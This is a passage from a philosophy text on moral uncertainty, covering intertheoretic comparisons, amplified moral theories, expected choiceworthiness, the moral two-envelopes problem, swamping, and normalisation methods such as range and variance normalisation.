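The book uses mass instead. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that one object has twice the mass of another. Absolutists hold that each object has an intrinsic mass, and that the ratio follows from the two masses. Comparativists hold that the mass relations between objects are more fundamental, so an object has a mass of 4 kg only in virtue of how it relates to others. Shamik Dasgupta emphasized a test case for this debate, a world just like ours except that everything is twice as massive. Absolutists count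 this world as a different possibility from ours, while comparativists count it as the same one because every mass ratio is unchanged.

MacAskill and colleagues adapt a version of absolutism from Brent Mundy, who took relations such as "greater than" to hold between mass properties themselves, not between the objects that have them. On his view, a property can exist even if nothing has it. The standard comparativist account has to assume that for any two objects there is a third with exactly their combined mass, but such an object may not exist in a finite universe. Mundy's account avoids this problem because it requires only that the combined mass exist as a property.

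In the moral version, degrees of choiceworthiness are properties that exist whichever moral theory is true. If the Benthamite view is true, the degrees of saving a stranger and doing nothing lie a certain distance apart. If the kinship view is true, they lie three times as far apart. Pure amplification then makes sense for the same reason that doubling every mass does.

MacAskill and colleagues also give reasons for absolutism that don't depend on moral uncertainty. Absolutism allows a simple reading of remarks such as "this could have been better", "this is better than it used to be" and "this is better than I thought", on which each compares the value a thing has with a value it might have had, once had or seemed to have. The usual objection to absolutism about mass is that it requires belief in abstract properties. That objection should trouble a moral realist less in the case of value,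 since someone who accepts moral facts has little reason to reject moral properties.

### Doubling everything

Comparativists reply that doubling everything changes nothing, so we have no reason to believe in the quantity that supposedly doubled. Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, explains that comparativists drop absolute masses on grounds of economy. In Tricard's summary, Dasgupta argues that "3 kg" only expresses a ratio to a chosen standard, which leaves absolute masses undetectable and dispensable. Jacobs notes that philosophers often object to absolute position in the same way. The moral parallel is close, because someone certain of a moral theory would make all the same choices if every difference in choiceworthiness on that theory doubled.

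In physics, however, the claim that doubling every mass changes nothing faces an objection. Martens, in *The (Un)detectability of Absolute Newtonian Masses*, develops an argument by Baker that absolute masses are detectable in a weak sense. A projectile escapes a planet only if its speed exceeds a threshold proportional to the square root of the planet's mass. If we double every mass and keep distances and speeds the same, a projectile that would have escaped may fall back. Jalloh (2022), in *The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries*, therefore gives up simple mass doubling and rebuilds the case against absolutism with transformations that preserve every quantity without units.

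This trouble for comparativists about mass is little help to absolutists about choiceworthiness. Doubling the masses makes a difference because the law of gravity relates mass to distance and time. Within a single moral theory, nothing relates the overall size of the stakes to anything else. That size could affect how strongly one should feel or what one should do under moral uncertainty, but those differences already presuppose a common scale.

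Amplified theories also don't require absolutism. The philosopher Schwarz tentatively suggests that relations of quantity might hold between merely possible objects, which would supply the objects that a finite universe lacks. A comparativist could similarly say that killing in a world where the kinship view is true is three times as bad as killing in a world where the Benthamite view is true, and that no intrinsic degrees of badness explain this. Someone can therefore accept Sophie's case without accepting the universal scale.

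MacAskill and colleagues report two objections from Tarsney. One is that even if choiceworthiness is an intrinsic property, an agent may have credence in theories that are not about such a property. They reply that their account of comparisons holds only if absolutism is assumed, and they allow that theories conditional on comparativism may be incomparable with theories conditional on absolutism. An agent who is unsure whether absolutism or comparativism is true may therefore have credence in theories that she cannot compare.

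The other objection imagines two people with the same credences in the same theories, except that every theory is amplified for one of them. In the running case, one person might have gaps of 10 and 30 and the other gaps of 20 and 60. Both favor B, the first by 8 to 6 and the second by 16 to 12, and they will agree in every other choice. Yet if the scale is absolute, they disagree about how much is at stake. There are infinitely many such sets of beliefs, and anyone who had to pick one would almost certainly pick a wrong one.

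MacAskill and colleagues accept that such a pair is possible, but say that nobody has to pick one, because acts' actual degrees of choiceworthiness help determine what a person's beliefs are about. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism. If it is right, Sophie's overall scale depends on the world rather than on her reasoning, and only the proportions between her theories affect her choices.

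### Comparisons without a scale

Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, keeps the proportions but not the scale. On his account, comparisons between theories depend on facts about morally uncertain agents. They result from an ideal deliberation, governed by epistemic norms, about what to do in light of one's uncertainty. One candidate norm is conservatism, on which we should revise our beliefs no more than we need to. If Sophie comes to doubt that relationships add value, conservatism requires her to keep her view of strangers, which puts the Benthamite view at 1. If she instead comes to think that everyone is family, it requires her to keep her view of family, which puts the kinship view at 3.

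MacAskill and colleagues reason in much the same way when they ask which view Sophie should adopt. If she was persuaded by simplicity, she should mostly believe the Benthamite view, and if by the arbitrariness of whom she is related to, the kinship view. Like Riedener, they appeal to conservatism to explain why she should not adopt a view on which strangers matter a million times as much as she had thought. But they treat this reasoning as evidence about where her new view lies on a scale that exists anyway, whereas Riedener thinks it makes the comparison true.

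Constructivism can therefore accept Sophie's pair of theories without accepting pure amplification. It is hard to see which epistemic norm would lead a utilitarian to double every value and change nothing else. Riedener goes further and doubts that our feelings about what matters have a correct absolute strength. Two people might agree about what matters and in what proportions, while one is always ten times as upset as the other, whether about a hangnail or an earthquake. If there were a correct strength, at least one of them would be wrong about how much everything matters, but he thinks that one is simply more emotional.

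The objection that Ross explains comparisons by the verdicts they are supposed to support seems to apply here too. Riedener answers that it presupposes an independent grasp of how large a difference in value is, which we do not have. On his view, a comparison's holding consists in certain prospects being better than others in light of one's uncertainty, and epistemic norms can explain why they are better. A harder case for him is an agent who has never moved from one view to another and finds both a rights view and a utilitarian view plausible. Conservatism cannot help her because she has no earlier belief to hold fixed, so other norms must settle how the two views compare. If the comparison does depend on earlier beliefs, two people with equal credences in the same rankings may have to act differently because their doubts arose in different ways.

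*The Hard Problem* reports significant objections to all the main accounts of comparison, including absolutism, and leans towards an approach that doesn't use theories. The agent spreads her credence directly over how choiceworthy each option might be and then takes the average, so it no longer matters how many versions of utilitarianism there are. She must still decide how likely it is that killing is twice as bad, relative to letting die, as she had supposed. But the approach defines the possible degrees of choiceworthiness only in relation to one another, so it cannot express the hypothesis that everything matters twice as much.

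## What amplified theories do to the expected value

Suppose, then, that the hypothesis does make sense, and that every amplified version of a theory is a theory in its own right. In the running case, the rights view (80%) favours refraining (B) by 10 and utilitarianism (20%) favours killing (A) by 30, so B wins by 8 to 6. The agent now moves 5 of her 20 utilitarian points to an amplified version with k = 4, on which the gap is 120. The case for A becomes

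0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 120 = 4.5 + 6 = 10.5

and she should kill. She is no more confident than before that killing is right, but 5% of her credence now contributes more to the sum than the other 15%.

### Credence times expected amplification

Suppose an agent has credence p in a view and divides it among versions with factors k₁, k₂ and so on, giving them credences q₁, q₂ and so on. If the original version favours an option by D, the whole view contributes

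(q₁ × k₁ + q₂ × k₂ + …) × D = p × K × D

where K is the average factor, with each version counting in proportion to its share of p. We can call K the view's expected amplification. In the example, three quarters of the utilitarian credence has a factor of 1 and one quarter has a factor of 4, so K is 1.75, and 0.2 × 1.75 × 30 = 10.5. A view's weight in the decision is therefore its credence times its expected amplification.

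The rights view can have amplified versions too. If K is a view's expected amplification, A wins when 6 × K(utilitarian) is greater than 8 × K(rights), so the ratio of K(utilitarian) to K(rights) must exceed 4/3. If the agent also moves a quarter of her rights credence to a version with k = 4, both views have an expected amplification of 1.75, and B wins by 14 to 10.5. The verdict flipped earlier only because she amplified the utilitarian view and not the rights view. Anyone who accepts amplified theories needs a reason for treating the views unequally, since on the account that MacAskill and colleagues defend, every theory has a version for every factor.

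Very little credence in an amplified version is enough to change the result to favor A. Moving credence q to a version with factor k adds q × (k − 1) × 30 to the case for A, and A has the higher expected choiceworthiness if this amount is more than 2.

| Credence moved to the amplified version | Factor that k must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.67 |
| 5% | 2.33 |
| 1% | 7.67 |
| 0.1% | 67.67 |
| 0.0001% | 66,667.67 |

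With 0.1% credence in a version with k = 68, A has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 8.01 to 8. However small the credence, a large enough factor will put A ahead, as long as the rights view stays the same.

Versions of a theory with smaller stakes do not offset the amplified ones. If the agent moves 5 points of credence to a version on which almost nothing matters, the case for A falls by at most 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, whereas moving them to an amplified version can raise it without limit. If someone becomes unsure how much is at stake on a view, and thinks the stakes are equally likely to be 4 times or a quarter of what she had supposed, the view's expected amplification is 2.125, so her doubt more than doubles its influence.

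### Spreading credence over the versions

MacAskill and colleagues use amplified theories to answer sceptics who say that utilitarianism and prioritarianism cannot be compared because no exchange rate between them has a better claim than any other. If "prioritarianism" names a class of theories, one for each factor, the agent only has to decide how plausible each version is, and does not need to find the right exchange rate. A version on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical resident of a rich country is worth a million times what utilitarianism says is much less plausible than one on which it is worth about the same. They say that a probability distribution over the versions is enough for the agent to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

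The agent is supposed to arrive at this distribution the way people generally do ethics, from intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. For example, the philosophers Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel object that utilitarianism leaves people without the dignity that comes from having rights. MacAskill and colleagues reply that there are two versions of utilitarianism with the same structure. Nobody has rights on the first version, but on the second, people have a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved, so they do have that dignity. An agent moved by the objection could shift her credence to the second version.

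That argument works because the two versions have different grounds. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that we have little basis for choosing between the versions in a pure amplification, where their grounds are the same. Neither version is simpler, and neither fits better with what else we know. We have only raw intuition left, and Baker doubts that it can rule out every version with enormous stakes. For instance, if some form of contractualism is true, acting in ways that we can justify to one another might simply be incredibly important.

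Some decision theorists would let an agent ignore possibilities she knows are false, even if she still has some credence in them. Baker argues that this would not help either. Suppose a version counts as too extreme once its factor reaches some threshold. Someone who rejects the version exactly at the threshold could easily have also rejected one whose factor is 0.0000001 lower, and would then have been wrong. On a common account of knowledge, a belief with so little margin for error is not knowledge. But this argument applies only near the threshold. We might still know that a version a billion times beyond it is false, and versions that extreme are the ones that would take over an agent's decisions. For those, Baker has to rely on the point about intuition.

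### When the average does not exist

A probability distribution is not quite enough, because it may have no finite average. Suppose the agent gives half of her utilitarian credence to a version with factor 2, a quarter to one with factor 4, an eighth to one with factor 8, and so on. Her credences are in order, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. But the expected amplification is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

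which is infinite. This is the arithmetic of the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss.

If the rights view has a finite expected amplification, the agent must now follow utilitarianism however little credence she has in it, since 0.2 times infinity and 0.000002 times infinity are both infinite. If she spreads her credence in the rights view in the same way, both sides of the comparison are infinite and the rule can't rank the options.

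These credences are not obviously unreasonable. A version with a factor of about a million gets a credence of about one in a million, which fits the judgement that it is far less plausible than a version near the ordinary scale. For the average to be finite, credence has to fall faster than the factors rise. If the shares are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, the expected amplification is 4. The agent would need an opinion about which of these two patterns better describes her doubts, and it is hard to imagine what she could base it on.

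She could set a maximum factor, but the answer then depends on where she sets it. With the original shares, excluding versions above 1,024 gives an expected amplification of about 10, and excluding those above roughly a million gives about 20. Both favour A in the running case, but if the options were closer, her choice would depend on the cut-off.

### The two-envelopes problem

The calculations so far kept the rights view's unit fixed and varied the utilitarian one. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure of the exchange rate and thinks the utilitarian unit is equally likely to be worth 4 rights units or a quarter of one. If she counts in rights units, the utilitarian gap of 30 is either 120 or 7.5, which averages 63.75, so A wins by 0.2 × 63.75 = 12.75 to 8. If she keeps the same beliefs about the exchange rate but counts in utilitarian units, the rights gap of 10 is either 2.5 or 40,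 which averages 21.25, so B wins by 0.8 × 21.25 = 17 to 6.

| Exchange rate | A, in rights units | B, in rights units | A, in utilitarian units | B, in utilitarian units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian unit worth 4 rights units | 24 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Utilitarian unit worth 1/4 of a rights unit | 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 32 |
| Average | 12.75 | 8 | 6 | 17 |

The choice of unit doesn't affect the relative strength of the cases for A and B within a row, but it changes how much each row matters compared with the other. If the utilitarian unit is worth 4 rights units, the case for A is three times as strong as the case for B in either unit. In rights units, A's lead in the first row (16) is larger than B's lead in the second (6.5). In utilitarian units, A's lead is 4 and B's is 26.

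The problem is named after an old puzzle. One of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one, and someone offers to let you swap. The other envelope is equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times as much on average, and you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains the mistake by supposing that the envelopes contain $10 and $20. If you hold the $20, swapping loses $10, and if you hold the $10, swapping gains $10. You get 1.25 only because "the amount in my envelope" refers to a different sum in each case.

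Brian Tomasik raised the moral version for comparisons between species in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering). In his example, we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. One view counts every animal equally, and another counts each in proportion to its number of neurons. An elephant is assumed to have a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure Tomasik notes is out of date. With equal credence in the two views, helping the elephants is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/4 as much as helping the human. But by the same calculation, helping the human is worth 5/4 as much as helping the elephants.

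Tomasik thinks such problems can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. If only pleasure matters and we don't know how much of it elephants feel, we can still measure both species in the same unit. When the uncertainty is about morality itself, each view has its own unit, and the scale problem returns. He therefore advises against averaging moral weights. Someone torn between counting a chicken as 2/3 of a human and as 1/10 should not settle on the average, 0.38. Tomasik would rather divide his resources between the two views as if advocates of each had bargained over the split.

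Shiller was defending estimates that do average across theories, from the Moral Weights Project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The project compares how much farmed animals of different species can suffer or flourish. It mostly assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, so its uncertainty is about which physical and behavioural signs indicate them. It also fixes the value of human welfare at 1 on every theory. Shiller justifies this by arguing that we know from our own experience how bad pain feels, and that learning how many neurons it takes would not make a migraine any better or worse. On this approach, 5/4 is correct for the elephants but mistaken for the human.

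An intelligent alien could object that it knows its own pain just as well as humans know theirs. If it fixed the value of alien welfare at 1, it might give humans a higher expected value than its own kind, while humans who fixed human welfare at 1 might give aliens the higher value. Shiller's approach can allow for this because each party has evidence that the other lacks. But it means that two careful reasoners who share all their public evidence may set opposite priorities.

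The agent in the running case has no such fixed point, because she can't find out by introspection how much a rights violation matters. In another of Shiller's problems, you think one charity is 5 times as effective as another, and an infallible oracle tells you that the true figure is 10. You could think better of the first charity, worse of the second, or both, and the oracle hasn't told you which. This suggests that our agent should ask what she would conclude if she learned that the utilitarian unit was worth 4 rights units. She should hold the rights unit fixed if she would conclude that suffering mattered more than she had supposed, and the utilitarian unit fixed if she would conclude that rights mattered less.

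She might also revise both units. Suppose she would double the utilitarian unit and halve the rights unit if the first exchange rate were correct, and do the opposite if the second were. Each view then has an expected amplification of 1.25, and B wins by 10 to 7.5, the same ratio as before she had any doubts. The two-envelopes problem therefore arises because an exchange rate gives only the ratio between two stakes, while an average also depends on how large the stakes are under one exchange rate compared with the other. If there is a universal scale of choiceworthiness, it determines this comparison, though the agent may have only intuition to help her find it. Otherwise, she must base the comparison on something else, such as the beliefs she would keep when changing her mind.

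An agent can also escape the problem by maximising the median value instead of the average, as one contributor observes in the online discussion *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything*. If the utilitarian unit is equally likely to be worth 1/4, 1 or 4 rights units, the median is 1 whichever unit the agent counts in, because inverting the exchange rates reverses their order but keeps the same one in the middle. But the median would still be 1 if the largest value were 4 million, so it stays consistent by ignoring how extreme the other values are. An agent who wanted to take the size of the stakes into account would lose much of what drew her to expected choiceworthiness if she switched to the median.

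### Swamping

A theory swamps the others when its stakes are so large that it decides almost every choice despite having little credence. Makins describes swamping and sensitivity to stakes as two aspects of the same phenomenon, and distinguishes both from the problem of infinite values, which may leave the expected value undefined.

Hedden's example of total and average utilitarianism involves no amplified theory, but it shows how a scale produces swamping. If the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness falls from x to x/2, total happiness rises by 6 billion × x and average happiness falls by x/2. If each view is scored by its own measure, the stakes are 12 billion times as large on the total view, so it determines the choice unless the agent is almost certain of the average view.

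Multiplying the average view's numbers by 12 billion makes the stakes equal in this choice, but not in others. Hedden argues that any rescaling only moves the point at which one view starts to outweigh the other. On the new scale, if the population would grow to 60 billion at half the average happiness, the total view outweighs the average view once its credence exceeds 20%. If the population would grow to only 13 billion at the same average, the total view needs more than 92% credence. Hedden concedes that this pattern is natural enough, since the size of the increase matters on the total view and not on the average view. But he objects that any choice of crossover point is arbitrary.

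With amplified theories, the average view can swamp the total view instead. Suppose the agent has 50% credence in each view on the simple scale, so that the total view dominates. She then moves one percentage point of credence from the average view to a version of it whose numbers are 1.2 trillion times as large. That point contributes 0.01 × 1.2 trillion × x/2 = 6 billion × x, twice as much as the total view contributes. Swamping by the total view at least reflects the number of people affected, but the amplified average view has no such reason for its larger numbers.

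MacAskill and colleagues admit that their account makes swamping more worrying. They consider an agent torn between total utilitarianism and a view that counts only people who already exist. About 7 billion people existed when they wrote, and they expected tens of trillions to live in the future. If existing people matter equally on both views, as is natural to assume, the total view would decide almost any choice that affects the long run, even for an agent who found it very unlikely.

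They nevertheless deny that this counts against the comparison, and argue by analogy with physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that the blast might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would infer that the destruction of the planet would be less bad if Teller were right. If a hypothesis implies that more is at stake, the agent should represent it that way, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral hypotheses differently. One may still worry that tiny probabilities of enormous value should not determine our choices, but that worry also arises for factual uncertainty.

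The reply is convincing for the total view, whose larger stakes follow from its claims about future people, but less so for pure amplification. Teller's hypothesis concerned what a bomb would do to nitrogen, so physicists could investigate it and lower their credence. How bad it would be to lose the planet was not in question. Baker notes that outlandish factual hypotheses usually do worse than ordinary ones on grounds such as simplicity and fit with what we know, whereas an amplified theory does about as well as the original. We therefore have no comparable reason to lower our credence as the factor rises, but the rule needs a finite average, which depends on credence falling fast enough.

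Amplification can also work against swamping. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who could tell a mildly harmful lie to save ten lives. He is nearly certain of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely worse than failing to save lives, so it seems that he must not lie. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that the mistake may be giving such a theory more than infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues think so little credence would be overconfident, because serious philosophers have held absolutist views.

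They suggest instead that Doug should be unsure how the two views compare. The views may agree about the value of saving a life, in which case lying is infinitely wrong on the absolutist view, or about the wrongness of the lie, in which case saving lives matters infinitely more on the utilitarian view than on the absolutist one. Doug in effect divides his utilitarian credence between an ordinary version of utilitarianism and an infinitely amplified one. On their figures, the amplified version favours lying 99 times as strongly as the absolutist view opposes it, so Doug should lie if he has at least 1/99 as much credence in that version as in absolutism. The result is sensible, but Doug gets it by adding a theory with stakes as extreme as those of the theory he wanted to resist, and a defender of absolutism could respond by adding an amplified absolutism.

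### Bounding the stakes

If swamping is just one instance of a general problem, the agent can use whatever solution decision theory offers. One candidate is to convert choiceworthiness into utility with a function that levels off. Baker tests 100 × tanh(x/100), where x is choiceworthiness and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This function nearly equals x when x is small and approaches 100 when x is large. In the running case, it has the effect one might hope for. With 5% credence in the version with k = 4, A still wins, by 8.5 to 8.0. With 0.1% credence in the version with k = 68, A loses, by 5.9 to 8.0. Even the divergent series becomes finite, and A wins by 14.5 to 8.0.

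But the function also removes real differences in stakes. In Baker's example, one theory favours an option by 100,000 and another favours the alternative by 10,000, with credences of 49% and 51%. The first option looks clearly better, but both numbers convert to almost exactly 100, so the alternative wins by 51 to 49. The választ of zero point also matters, which it did not before. If we add 200 to both utilitarian numbers in the running case, the utility gap between A and B on that view shrinks from 29 to less than 2.

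Baker's other objection is that an agent who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use such a function. As a theory's stakes grow, the score of the option it favours keeps rising under plain expected choiceworthiness but barely rises under the bounded rule. If the agent weighs the two rules as she weighs moral theories, the unbounded rule will outweigh the bounded one. She could follow the bounded rule without weighing the two, but Baker thinks that would require an argument.

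A rule that gives extra weight to worse possibilities does not remove the problem unless it reduces very small probabilities to zero, because a larger factor can always make up for a smaller weight. A rule that does reduce them to zero can treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and an almost certain prize of one penny as a sure gain of a penny.

### What the agent would want if the theory were true

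Makins traces swamping to a different source. Decision theory normally works with what an agent wants, but expected choiceworthiness takes its numbers from the theories, and the agent has to accept whatever they contain. Makins would replace the choiceworthiness of an option with its desirability to the agent on the supposition that the theory is true. In symbols, she should maximise

ED(a) = p₁ × d(a|T₁) + p₂ × d(a|T₂) + … + pₙ × d(a|Tₙ)

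where d(a|T₁) is how much she would want option a, all things considered, if she supposed that theory 1 was true.

Her answer combines her commitment to morality with her own interests and anything else she cares about, so it need not grow in proportion to a theory's stakes. Suppose she would want A over B by 30 if ordinary utilitarianism were true, and by only 40 if the amplified version with k = 68 were true. With 0.1% credence in the amplified version, the case for A is 0.199 × 30 + 0.001 × 40 = 6.01. If her desires about the rights view match its numbers, B still wins with 8, because the amplified version influences her choice only as much as she would be willing to let it.

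The proposal also answers the two-envelopes problem, because all the numbers measure the strength of one person's desires. The philosopher Richard Bradley denies that we can compare desires across suppositions, because he takes a supposition to be the standpoint from which one evaluates, not part of what one evaluates. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that a trip to the beach is more appealing if it is sunny than if it rains. He adds that we have no trouble comparing how likely things are on different suppositions.

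Some philosophers hold that a moral judgement necessarily motivates whoever makes it. If the motivation had to match the stakes, swamping would return. But on a weaker form of the view, a moral judgement always provides some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. This weaker form allows desires to rise more slowly than the stakes.

The proposal helps least with the person for whom MacAskill and colleagues designed their rule, someone who cares only about doing what is right. If her desires follow each theory's numbers exactly, the sum is the same as before. Makins accepts that swamping can still occur for such an agent, and thinks it unobjectionable if her desires really are that extreme. He also doesn't claim that an agent whose desires respond less to those numbers is beyond moral criticism, since his rule concerns only how to pursue what one wants. But an agent who is unsure how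 much is at stake may be asking how strongly she ought to care, and she can't get the answer from a rule that starts from how strongly she would care.

Theory individuation is also a problem, because an agent's desires may depend on how she describes a theory. Exact duplicates leave expected choiceworthiness unchanged because they have the same choiceworthiness values by definition. But if the agent lists utilitarianism once as a duty to relieve suffering and once as a duty to maximise a total, she may want A more strongly under the first description. Dividing her credence between the two entries would then change the verdict, unless she first noticed that they were the same theory and made her desires agree.

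## The view that a theory has no stakes beyond its structure

The remedies so far leave amplified theories on the agent's list and are meant to limit their influence. A more radical response is to deny that amplified theories exist, on the grounds that a moral theory is nothing more than its structure.

### The arbitrary-unit argument

The main argument for this view begins with the premise that a theory's ranking of gambles fixes the ratios between its differences in choiceworthiness. A claim about the size of one difference therefore only compares it with another on the same theory. If choiceworthiness is nothing more than a theory's ranking of options and gambles, no further fact could make a unit on one theory larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another. MacAskill and colleagues, who reject the argument, credit it to Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015).

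Amplification is the clearest case. In the running example, the utilitarian view ranks option C equal to a one-in-three chance of A, and amplifying the view by 4 doesn't change that ranking. Because the two versions agree on every choice, anyone who says that more is at stake on the amplified version has to explain what there is more of without appealing to a difference in how they rank options.

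Economists face the same problem when they compare the strength of different people's preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, note that two people's utility functions give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. But they add that we very often seem able to make such comparisons, so the parallel does not clearly favour the sceptic.

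Even closely related theories can lack an obvious shared unit. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. But MacAskill and colleagues show that equating the value of saving one person on both views doesn't give a consistent exchange rate, because the rate depends on who is saved. Suppose that a drug would give Annie nine more years, and that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view, so a prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian ones. If she is 64, saving her is worth 73 − 64 = 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so a prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5. This example rules out only one way to set a shared unit, whereas the arbitrary-unit argument, if sound, rules out all of them.

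MacAskill and colleagues think this view goes too far. Killing animals is much worse if they have rights as humans do than if they do not, and this comparison between two moral views seems perfectly clear. A sceptic can try to reinterpret such remarks as claims about rank. When James calls extramarital sex a minor wrong and Jane calls it an abomination, perhaps he ranks it as better than lying and she ranks it as worse. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ranks could not explain why someone unsure about animal rights should avoid factory-farmed chicken even if she thinks eating it is probably fine. This reply works only against a sceptic who agrees that she should avoid the chicken.

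### Sceptics and structuralists

Someone who accepts that a theory is only its structure can respond in two ways. Sceptics conclude that theories cannot be compared. Gracely had already reached this conclusion by a different argument in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*. John Broome holds that theories are almost never comparable.

Structuralists conclude that we should compare theories by their structure, since there is nothing else to compare them by. They rescale every theory so that some feature of its numbers, such as the range, is the same size for all of them. An agent can then still average across theories, and no theory dominates the average merely because someone used larger numbers to represent it.

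There are several features to choose from. Write min, max and mean for the lowest, highest and average choiceworthiness that a theory assigns to the n options, and σ for the standard deviation:

σ = √{[(CW(a₁) − mean)² + … + (CW(aₙ) − mean)²] / n}

The variance is σ². The main methods then replace CW(a) with the following numbers.

| Method | Normalised choiceworthiness of option a |
|---|---|
| Range normalisation | (CW(a) − min) / (max − min) |
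| Max-mean | (CW(a) − mean) / (max − mean) |
| Mean-min | (CW(a) − mean) / (mean − min) |
| Variance normalisation | (CW(a) − mean) / σ |

Only the divisor affects the agent's choices, because subtracting a constant from all of a theory's numbers shifts every option equally. A theory that assigns every option the same number would have a divisor of zero, so each method leaves it unchanged.

None of these methods can tell a theory from an amplified version of it. Suppose the amplified version assigns k × CW(a) + c, and write m for the number that a method subtracts and s for its divisor. On the amplified version these become k × m + c and k × s, so

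[k × CW(a) + c − (k × m + c)] / (k × s) = (CW(a) − m) / s

and the two theories end up with identical numbers. In the running case, with only A and B available, range normalisation turns the gaps of 10 and 30 into gaps of 1. B wins by 0.8 to 0.2, and it would still do so if the agent moved all her utilitarian credence to a version with k = 1,000,000.

### Choosing a feature to equalise

Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), calling it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier criticised the corresponding rule for people. He said one could just as well set each person's worst option at 0 and the sum of all their options at 1, which amounts to mean-min. Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart had not equalised the gap between the mean and the maximum. Sen and Sepielli wanted to show that the choice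 of range was arbitrary, not to recommend an alternative.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the choice is not arbitrary, and compare how the methods affect theories of different shapes. To illustrate their comparison with numbers, suppose there are ten options, and on every theory the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 10. The table shows the gap between the best and worst options after normalisation.

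| Theory | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar: five options at 0, five at 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outlier: one at 0, eight at 5, one at 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.47 |
| Top-heavy: one at 0, nine at 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Bottom-heavy: nine at 0, one at 10 | 1 | 1.11 | 10 | 3.33 |

The bottom-heavy theory is the top-heavy one turned upside down, but max-mean makes the gap nine times as large on the top-heavy theory, and mean-min makes it nine times as large on the bottom-heavy theory. It is hard to think of a reason for either difference.

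Range normalisation treats these two alike, but it handles the bipolar and outlier theories badly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong, and 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She therefore must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

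Variance normalisation does better because most options lie close together on the utilitarian view, so that view's standard deviation is small compared with its range. Whether it permits the lie depends on how many options involve billions of lives. If many do, saving one family would again count for almost nothing.

### Equal say

Lockhart defended his principle by analogy with an election, in which each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Sepielli objected that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli about real comparisons. In their view, if little is at stake on a theory, the agent should represent it that way, and fairness is irrelevant.

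But MacAskill and colleagues think the idea has a place when there is no fact about how two theories compare. Total and average utilitarianism, for example, can each swamp the other, depending on the scale. If they cannot be compared, no fact about the stakes could justify a scale that favours one of them. MacAskill and colleagues therefore look for a scale that gives every theory "equal say", so that a theory's influence over a wide variety of decisions depends only on the agent's credence in it.

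Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two ways to make this precise. One starts with a uniform theory, on which all options are equally choiceworthy. Such a theory has no say because it never affects a decision, so they propose to measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. They illustrate this with three theories and two options, X and Y.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
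| Option X | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| Option Y | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

We can plot each theory as a point, with its number for X on the horizontal axis and its number for Y on the vertical axis. The uniform theories form the diagonal line on which the two numbers are equal. The point on this line nearest to T1 is (−1.5, −1.5), where both options have T1's mean. By Pythagoras, the distance from T1 to this point is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54. The distances from T2 and T3 to the line are about 0.71 and 2.12.

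With n options, the squared distance is the sum of n squared differences from the mean, or n × σ², where σ is the standard deviation. The distance is therefore √n × σ. Since n is the same for every theory, equal distances mean equal standard deviations. Dividing each theory's differences from the mean by its σ gives (−1, 1) for T1, (−1, 1) for T2 and (1, −1) for T3. T1 and T2 now coincide, as they should on this approach, because T1 is T2 amplified with k = 5.

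The result depends on using Euclidean distance. If we instead add up the absolute differences between a theory and a uniform one, equal distance means an equal average deviation from the median. If we take only the largest difference, equal distance means an equal range, which is Lockhart's principle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because it is the only measure in this family that treats every direction in the space alike. They admit that it is not obviously the correct measure, so the argument excludes max-mean and mean-min more firmly than it excludes range normalisation.

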